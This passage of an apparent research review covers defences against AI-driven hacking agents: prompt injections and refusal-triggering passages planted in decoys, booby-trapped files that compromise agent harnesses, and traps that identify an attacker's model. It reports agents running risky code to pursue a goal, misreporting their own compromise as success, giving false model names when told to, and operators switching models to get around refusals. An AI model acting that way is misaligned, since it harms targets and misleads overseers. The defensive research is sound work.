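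It is less clear why agents that had recognised the injection sent anything to the address. They may have partly obeyed it, or they may have been testing the address, as intruders often do when they find a new one on a server. An empty message is a reasonable way to see how an address responds. The 27 messages are therefore weak evidence that the agents followed the instruction.

They are better evidence that a language model was present, since a simple bot would not have picked the word "Mixtral" out of a paragraph of English. An injection can therefore still detect agents, as it did on Reworr and Volkov's public honeypot, but it may also expose the honeypot, which Pasquini and colleagues call "burning" it.

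Better training probably explains much of the contrast with Mantis, but the tests also differed in other ways. The newer test copied its wording from AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train their models against it. It also delivered the message at the start of the visit, whereas Mantis waited until the agent had apparently broken in. A new message sent at a better moment might work better. Pasquini and colleagues suspect that repeatedly improving the injection would eventually lead to something like their injection-free version, in which the server requests the model's name as part of its normal procedure.

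### Text that makes a model refuse

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short passages that work by making a model refuse, whereas an ordinary injection fails if the model refuses to follow it. The passages are on subjects that the model's developer or provider does not allow it to handle. Tracebit put a passage inside a canary, in this case a fake secret in a company's cloud account, and waited for an attack agent to read it.

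The company wanted a canary that could stop an attack as well as report it. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in an earlier trial the best agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave the defender only about eight minutes' head start.

Once the agent has read the secret, the passage is part of its prompt. The model may then refuse to continue because of its safety training, or a filter run by the company that serves the model may block the request and return an error. Retrying would probably give the same result as long as the passage stayed in the prompt.

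The passage can stop an attack even if the agent doesn't believe it or do what it says. If the provider's filter blocks the prompt, even a model that recognised the passage as a trap could be unable to continue. A stopped attack therefore doesn't show whether the agent took the decoy for a real secret or recognised it as a fake.

The subject that stopped an agent depended on the model. Passages about dangerous biology stopped the Western models, and passages in Chinese about politically sensitive topics often stopped Chinese models that ran on Chinese providers' servers. Tracebit mostly avoided the subject of hacking, because an agent that has reached the secret is evidently willing to hack. This may also explain why Heckel's appeals to stop had so little effect, since they were objections to a task that neither GPT-4o nor Llama had refused.

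Tracebit tried many passages before finding ones that worked. A passage that makes a model refuse when the prompt contains little else usually fails during an attack, when the prompt already contains tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) of other material. Tracebit first tested candidate passages on agents doing routine jobs in a small simulated account and discarded most of the passages.

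The main trial used much the same set-up as Tracebit's time-wasting trial, an imitation company with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Tracebit scored 152 runs by five models, some in a clean account and some in an account with one added secret that contained a planted passage.

| Model | Result | Clean account | With the planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
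| All five | Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gained full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Completed at least one attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Gained full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Completed at least one attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Completed at least one attack path | 80% | 22% |

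These effects are very large, but the zeros are less certain than they look, because 152 runs is only about 15 per model in each condition. An agent that fails 15 times out of 15 could still have a true success rate of up to 18%.

The attacks that still succeeded were mostly minor. An agent could complete a small step, such as reading a particular piece of protected data, before it found the secret. In more serious attacks, the agent nearly always explored enough to find the secret.

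The clean account contained no decoys, so the difference combines the effect of the passage with any effect of the canary that held it. The canary probably contributed little, because ordinary canaries alone hardly ever stopped agents in Tracebit's later time-wasting trial. Tracebit now offers the passages as an option in its product, so it has a commercial interest in this result too.

#### Models that don't refuse

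The method works only if the model or its provider's filter refuses. Anyone with a downloadable model can modify it to remove most of its refusals, and Tracebit has not tested such models. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* points out that it is not known whether these modified models are capable attackers or whether the passages affect them.

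Even an unmodified model might behave differently on the attacker's own hardware. GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi can be downloaded, but Tracebit's agents used them through named providers. An operator who runs one privately removes the provider's filter, leaving only the model's own training. Tracebit doesn't separate the effects of the filter and the training, so the passages could be much weaker against a privately run model.

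At least one operator has also switched models after a refusal. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations with databases open to the internet. Three of the installations were set up to use American models. Check Point saw safety measures interrupt the work only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

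That operator's model may have objected to hacking rather than reacted to a planted passage, but the same response would get around a passage aimed at one family of models. The defender could plant passages for several families. The operator would also have to notice the problem first, which might take a while. In one cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined, the agents produced 400,791 messages on 292 objectives without further instructions from the operator.

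The passages can also interrupt a company's own AI agents if those agents read a secret that contains one. Tracebit suggests choosing passages that affect only models the company doesn't use. A company that relies on Claude could plant the Chinese political passages and leave out the biological ones, but it would have less protection against attackers who also use Claude.

### Files that compromise the attacker

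An operator can switch models if one refuses, but nearly every attack agent has to open files from its target. NebuSec exploited this need with ArtexPot, its set of seven decoys for ARTEX. None of the traps that worked depends on instructing the model.

*ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) sorts the decoys into three classes. One decoy exploits a flaw in a common tool that the agent uses to retrieve files. Three contain data that runs code when the agent opens it in the usual way. The other three offer working credentials, but the agent can get them only by running software that the target supplies.

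NebuSec tested the first six decoys on version 0.3.15 of ARTEX with its default settings. It tried each decoy three times on a DeepSeek model and three times on GPT-5.6. In 33 of the 36 runs, NebuSec ran its own code in the agent's environment, usually in under three minutes and once in 27 seconds. It counted a run as a success only if the agent's machine connected back and NebuSec also ran four further programs there.

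The traps worked in all 18 runs with DeepSeek and in 15 of 18 with GPT-5.6, a difference that could be chance. But none of NebuSec's eight direct prompt injections worked, and @IT reports that its 17 command injections, which try to insert a command into something the agent's software will execute, also failed.

#### The harness made each mistake worse

ARTEX's design accounts for much of the damage. All its agents work in a single container, where they have full administrator rights. The container also holds the API key billed for model use and the passwords to the operator's database, and it has unrestricted internet access, so one malicious file can expose everything in it.

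NebuSec recommends opening files from a target in a disposable environment that contains no secrets. The model could still make the same mistake there, but its operator would lose very little. Mantis's designers warned in 2024 that careful attackers might isolate their agents in this way. The 33 successes therefore reflect ARTEX's default settings as much as the models' judgement.

Many real operators may well use those defaults. The ten exposed databases that Check Point found suggest that some operators pay little attention to their own security. But ARTEX exists in more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and some may handle files differently. NebuSec has published its decoys, so people who maintain these variants can test them against the decoys.

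#### Recognition did not protect the agents

ARTEX normally runs three worker agents at once. In some runs, one worker realised that a file was dangerous and recorded a warning, but another worker then loaded the same file. The workers cannot share such warnings immediately. In these cases it is hard to say whether "the agent" recognised the trap, because one worker did but the system still loaded the file. The defender's telemetry would show only that something had opened the file.

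According to NebuSec, agents that met the decoys with working credentials understood that running outside code was risky but ran it anyway, because they gave priority to the goal of the attack. This shows a gap between recognition and action more clearly than most of the questionnaire cases do, because the agent could lose something. However, the loss fell mainly on the operator, whose keys were in the container, while the agent's task was to get into the target. An agent whose instructions don't mention the operator's security may give that risk little weight. The reward was also genuine, so an agent with nothing valuable in its container could reasonably have made the same choice.

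NebuSec designed the seventh decoy after studying the first 36 runs, and it succeeded in all eight of its runs. NebuSec watched each run for six to ten minutes, and no agent realised that its own environment had been broken into. In the last four runs, NebuSec had removed the hidden malicious code and left only a deliberate weakness in the supplied software, so an agent that searched for malicious code would have found none.

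Some agents saw real signs of the break-in but reported them as a flaw in the target, when the agents themselves had been compromised. An operator reading such a report would think the attack was succeeding, while the defender had access to the operator's keys. Check Point found a similar mistake in real use. In the cryptocurrency campaign, which earned the attacker nothing, agents sometimes took a successful server reply as proof that they had stolen money.

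#### The public version

The attacks achieved less in the five verified sessions on NebuSec's own website than in the laboratory. NebuSec's code ran with an ordinary user's permissions instead of an administrator's, and the company could not confirm which of the visitor's actions had triggered it. NebuSec also found no sign that the code had reached the computer outside the agent's environment. These sessions show that hostile files can work on agents NebuSec doesn't control, but the success rate is unknown because the number of agents that visited without opening a file is unknown.

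### Whether defenders may strike back

The public version of ArtexPot collects basic information about the visitor, then disconnects without keeping access. According to David, NebuSec describes the project as for research and demonstration only, and warns that hacking back without authorisation is illegal in many jurisdictions. Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis's counterstrike only on isolated machines, and give legal and ethical concerns as one reason for developing the tarpit as an alternative.

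A defender also can't be sure whose machine a hostile file will affect. An attacker may be working from another victim's server. ARTEX is also a tool for authorised security tests, and a tester who mistypes an address could lose a client's data to a stranger's decoy.

Tracebit's passages and the Mantis tarpit raise fewer of these problems, because neither gives the defender access to another person's computer. A booby-trapped file is placed on the defender's own server, but its code runs on the visitor's machine. Anyone using such files outside a laboratory would need legal advice for each country involved, and usually won't know in advance which countries those are.

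## Experiments that infer the attacker's model and harness

A defender can use a booby-trapped file to learn what software an attacker uses, but the file has to run code on someone else's machine. Pasquini and colleagues tried to identify this software from the requests an attack agent sends to its target. They wanted to know which model and version chooses the actions and which harness carries them out.

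Anyone who can question a model can identify it fairly easily. LLMmap, an earlier tool by two of the same researchers, sends an application eight chosen questions and identifies the model from the answers. The owner of an ordinary honeypot can't question the agent's model and, unlike the owner of a fake AI service, sees only the effects of the agent's commands.

### Making the answer a condition of entry

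A honeypot's owner controls what an agent must do to reach its goal. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that require the agent to do something revealing at each step towards a prize. They call these services shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which saying "Sibboleth" instead of "Shibboleth" gave a speaker away.

One trap is an MCP server that offers keys and database passwords for a set of substations. MCP has an optional feature called sampling, which lets a server ask the connecting agent's model to write something. The trap makes this feature compulsory and adds a field for the model's name. An agent that leaves the field empty gets an error message about the missing name. When the agent asks for the keys, the server requests three texts: a log entry about the planned work, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. It releases the keys after it accepts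 the last text.

By then the agent has named a model and written three prose samples, without receiving any instruction that conflicts with its task. None of the agents treated the name field as hostile during the attack, although all of them recognised a planted instruction that asked for the same information.

A gate, in the researchers' terms, is any point where the attacker has to supply an input. Some gates are more revealing than others. To compare them, the researchers use the total variation distance between the inputs of two attackers, P and Q:

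TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum, over all possible inputs x, of |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose a gate offers two usernames. One attacker picks the first 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and another picks them 20% and 80% of the time. The total variation distance between the attackers is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If both attackers are equally common, the best guess from a single login is right 75% of the time, and three independent logins raise that to 84%. The distance ranges from 0, where the inputs don't help tell the attackers apart, to 1, where a single input is enough to identify the attacker.

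The discriminative power of a gate is the expected distance over all pairs of different attackers. This average can be high even if the gate cannot tell some pairs apart. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so a gate that separated 104 pairs perfectly and one pair not at all would score 0.99.

Nobody can list every text a model might write, so the researchers have to estimate the distance for prose. They had Claude Opus 5 design a trap, ran attacks on it with five models, and asked another agent to sort the records by attacker. They then interviewed the attackers and had the trap revised. The five models were among the 15 in the final test, so the traps may work less well on models that had no part in their design.

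### Choosing among the names an agent gives

Agents often give several model names. They declared a name more than once in 80% of the runs and gave at least one false name in 32%. Many of the false names belong to retired models. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 claimed to be GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these names are common in training data, or that developers trained newer models on the output of older ones.

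In an extreme case, Grok 4.6 made 123 connection attempts under 69 different names and spellings. It used the name GPT-4o in the first and last attempts, and its real name once, a few minutes after it started.

The researchers accept the first valid name an agent gives. A name is valid if it has the right format, refers to a language model, and is not on a list of placeholders and commonly borrowed names. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six names from that list before its own, which the rule correctly picked. Over all runs, the first name of any kind was correct 76% of the time, and the first valid name was correct 89% of the time. The rule failed in only one of the runs in which the agent gave its true name.

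The list also causes errors, because it includes the July 2024 version of Mistral Large, a downloadable model that an operator could still be running. If an agent truthfully gave that name, the rule would skip it. The list will need regular updates, because later models may wrongly give the names that agents give truthfully today.

### Recognising a model by its writing

When an agent gives no valid name, the researchers look at how it writes. Their classifier works in three steps:

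1. It breaks the agent's prose into sequences of two to five characters within words. "Rotate", for example, contains "ro", "rot" and "tate". It counts the sequences and gives less weight to those that appear in most texts.
2. It averages the counts over everything the agent wrote, which produces a profile f.
3. It compares f with a stored profile T for each known model, averaged over earlier attacks by that model, and picks the closest.

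"Closest" means the smallest angle between f − μ and T − μ, where μ is the average of all the stored profiles. Subtracting μ removes what the models have in common, which is a lot when they all write about the same substations. To add a new model, the defender needs only a few recorded attacks by it.

The test covered seven kinds of task, from finding weaknesses to getting in unnoticed. The researchers ran six attacks for each pairing of model and harness. The table shows how often they correctly identified which of the 15 models was used. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

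| Trap | Declared name only | Writing only | Declared name, or writing if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change desk for other agents | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | Not collected | Not applicable |

Most of the accuracy comes from agents giving their names. Analyzing the agents' writing adds only two or three percentage points, partly because the method ignores it whenever a valid name exists. It helps most with models that are less likely to name themselves, such as Hy3, for which it raised accuracy from 69% to 79%.

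The classifier still did much better than chance from writing alone, with the right model among its top three guesses in 67% of runs on the MCP server and 78% on the change desk. But the results varied widely by model. Averaged over the traps, it identified Grok 4.6 from writing in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

### Signs of the harness

A harness leaves few traces in an agent's prose, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for traces of how it handles commands. They built a decoy that seems to manage software updates for a group of machines, and tested it on four harnesses. Its log leaks three credentials, and any one of them gets the agent in. Some harnesses shorten certain credentials before the model sees them:

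| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part token | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

An agent that logs in with the complete three-part token is probably running in OpenCode or Claude Code. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw shorten the token and mark the omitted text with different characters, so a shortened token identifies which of the two the agent is running in.

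To test for a time limit, the decoy also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records how the harness responds. Some harnesses cut the command off at a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model do something else. The decoy also gets the agent to check several machines at once. If the model requests four checks in one step, some harnesses run them in parallel, so the requests overlap, while others wait for each answer before sending the next request.

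The researchers wrote their rules from the harnesses' source code before running the attacks, so they could not have fitted the rules to the results. The rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs. Firm evidence settled the question in 44% of runs, and the answer was right in all of them. The other correct answers relied on weaker evidence that the model could also have produced, such as by setting its own time limit. The weaker evidence was misleading in three runs, and three very short visits provided no usable evidence.

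The 92% also depends on runs that paired Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, because the researchers couldn't test either without the other. The published percentages correspond to 72 runs, 27 of them with this pair. In 16 of the 27, the answer rested on the weaker evidence, so the rules may partly reflect habits of Opus 5. Without the 27 runs, the rules were right in 40 of 45 cases, or 89%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing among four.

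These results apply to default settings. An operator can change a time limit, and a new version of a harness may mask credentials differently.

### Agents told to lie

An attacker can most easily defeat the name field by telling the agent to lie. Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models in their prompts never to reveal their identity and to give a particular false name whenever asked. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in 8%. The combined method accepts any valid name as true, so its accuracy fell from 100% without the instruction to 8% with it.

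The instruction hardly changed the agents' writing. The classifier identified 81% of these attackers from their prose without the instruction and 77% with it. The researchers therefore propose believing a declared name only if the defender has a stored profile for that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raised accuracy on lying agents from 8% to 79%.

The fix worked because all three false names belonged to models without stored profiles. If an operator told DeepSeek to claim to be Qwen3.8-Max, which has a profile, the method would misidentify it as Qwen3.8-Max. A defender could check whether the prose matches the claimed model, but the writing classifier was only 54% accurate in the main test, so this check could reject many correct names. The classifier was 81% accurate on these six models and their single task before any false names were introduced, so the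 79% result looks optimistic for other attackers.

### Identifying a model from shell commands

*Trace* (2026), by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, identifies the model family behind an attack from the shell commands it runs on a honeypot, without special gates. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it correctly identifies the family in 98% of sessions with seven models. Their own combined method reached 91% and 92% in the main test, but *Trace*'s task was easier in two ways.

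The seven models in the Trace experiment each came from a different family. The 15 models in the shibboleth test included pairs of close relatives from DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, which the method had to tell apart. Trace's training and test sessions also came from a single scenario with no variation in the task.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified the models behind web-browsing agents from their clicks, scrolling and timing. They scored the results with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrong identifications. On two sets of tasks, the score was about 0.97 with two candidate models, 0.81 to 0.85 with eight, and 0.74 to 0.78 with 14. Changing the task lowered the score more than adding candidates did. Classifiers trained on one set of Wikipedia questions scored 0.75 to 0.79 on similar questions but only 0.41 to 0.50 on the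 other set.

If the results for clicks also hold for shell commands, Trace's 98% figure would fall considerably with more models and unfamiliar goals. Trace's big advantage is that every SSH honeypot that lets visitors type commands already collects the evidence it needs. The SSH shibboleth trap also records commands, but Pasquini and colleagues have not yet tried to identify models from them.

### Separating the model from the harness

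An agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its harness, so a classifier can easily learn to recognise the combination. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with six models in two browsing harnesses. A classifier trained on one harness scored about 0.8 when tested on the same harness, but only between 0.10 and 0.21 on the other, which is roughly the level of guessing. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

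Prose seems to depend much less on the harness. When Pasquini and colleagues left a whole harness out of the stored profiles and tested on it, the writing classifier's accuracy fell from 45% to 41% on the MCP server and from 54% to 51% on the change desk. This makes sense because a harness limits which clicks are possible and how quickly they can follow each other, but it usually sends the model's text as written. Unfamiliar tasks cut the accuracy from 45% to 36% on the MCP server but made no difference on the change desk.

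Investigators get the most accurate results when they know the harness. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed LIDAR for customers who suspect that a provider has secretly swapped the model behind their coding agent. The customer gives the agent three pairs of small programming jobs. In one, a test contradicts the written requirements. LIDAR records how the agent checks its work, recovers from errors and resolves the conflict. With separate reference data for each of three harnesses, LIDAR identified the correct model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases.

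A honeypot's owner can't assign the attacker programming jobs and doesn't know the harness in advance. The owner could identify the harness first, then identify the model by comparing the attack with data from that harness alone, but getting the harness wrong would probably make the model guess wrong too. If the owner identified the harness correctly 92% of the time, and the model 95% of the time when the harness was right, both would be right about 87% of the time.

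Running every model in every harness separates the influence of the model from that of the harness. Pasquini and colleagues did this with 14 of their models and their three main harnesses. This is often impossible with commercial products. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares web agents and runs three open-source ones on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so differences between them come from the harness. But the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come with their own models, so differences between those could come from either the model or the harness.

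The operator's instructions affect behaviour too. When Lugoloobi and colleagues told browsing agents to follow a fixed procedure, the score of a classifier trained on ordinary behaviour fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Training on the new behaviour raised it to 0.96, but a honeypot's owner doesn't have an unknown operator's instructions, so they can't collect matching examples.

### Attackers outside the known set

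The experiments described so far mostly involve models already included in the classifier. A real attacker may use a new model, an obscure one, or a familiar one modified to remove its refusals. Pasquini and colleagues' writing classifier always returns one of its stored models, so it will misidentify any other model.

LIDAR can also answer "unknown". Wang, Xie and colleagues found that, in one of its harnesses, it correctly named the model in 76% of attempts by registered models and wrongly gave a registered name to 15% of attempts by unregistered ones. The share of names that are right therefore depends on how common unregistered models are. It is at most 83% if they make half of all attempts, and at most 36% if they make nine in ten.

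Unfamiliar models were even harder to flag among browsing agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier mostly scored above 0.6 on this task, and 0.84 at best, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Seed 2.0 Lite was the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it. But when it was left out of training, the score for flagging it as unfamiliar was below 0.5 on three of four sets of tasks, meaning it tended to look more familiar than the models used in training.

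New models often resemble older ones because developers train them on the older models' output. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a comparison of ten agents, reports that models related in this way solve problems more similarly. A classifier may therefore recognise the family of a model that is new to it but get the version wrong.

Declared names don't have this limitation, since an agent can give a name that no one has on file. In a first, small public deployment, Pasquini and colleagues' traps recorded real attack attempts. In one, the agent declared that it was DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which the researchers had tested. The traps can therefore get answers outside the laboratory, but nobody can check whether this answer was true. The defence against lying agents would also have discarded the name, because the researchers had no stored profile for that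 model.

Proprietary models are underrepresented among the 15 models because the most capable ones generally refused the attack tasks. The researchers could use Claude Opus 5 only through a programme for approved security work. Criminals meet the same refusals, and at least one ARTEX operator switched to more permissive Chinese models because of them, so the selection may be closer to what real attackers use than it seems. The experiment still gives little evidence of how well the traps would identify a proprietary model that an attacker had tricked into cooperating.

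Many visitors will also leave before a honeypot has enough data to identify them. In the browsing study, the score was only 0.29 after 20 recorded events and 0.72 after 100. A trap that requires a name and three pieces of prose would reveal nothing about an agent that only asks for a version number and leaves, as Unit 42's DeepSeek agent usually did.

### The same model in different hands

Knowing the model and harness can help a defender choose a response, because some responses, such as Tracebit's passages, stop only some models. This knowledge can also help researchers track which tools attackers use over time. It does not identify the operator, because anyone can download an open model and a free harness.

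In the campaign that Unit 42 documented, the operator used the aliases knaithe and KnYuan and had set up other models besides DeepSeek, including Qwen. A shibboleth trap on one of the targets might have identified DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, but it would not have revealed the aliases. If the operator had switched to Qwen, the trap's records might have looked like those of a different attacker. Investigators could also mistake several attackers for one if they share a harness. Microsoft has named six groups that use ARTEX, so even a certain identification of that harness would leave at least six candidates.

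The operator's intent is equally unclear, because a hired tester and a thief can run the same model in the same harness, and both may tell the model that the work is authorised.

Analysts have traditionally identified attackers by their methods, but agents also make this less reliable. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. They ran 20 attacks on two simulated networks, each defended by an AI. All ten attacks on the simulated company network succeeded, and 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used in them appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating. A good match is unsurprising because the researchers had built the agents' prompts from those profiles. Techniques that many groups share would also count as a match for each of them. But an operator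 could just as easily copy a profile into a prompt to make an attack resemble another group's.

In eight of those ten attacks, the agents also took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing its computers, and used it to control the network. None of the five profiles included this tactic. An analyst who saw it in several break-ins might attribute them all to one group, even though the break-ins had only the attackers' software in common.
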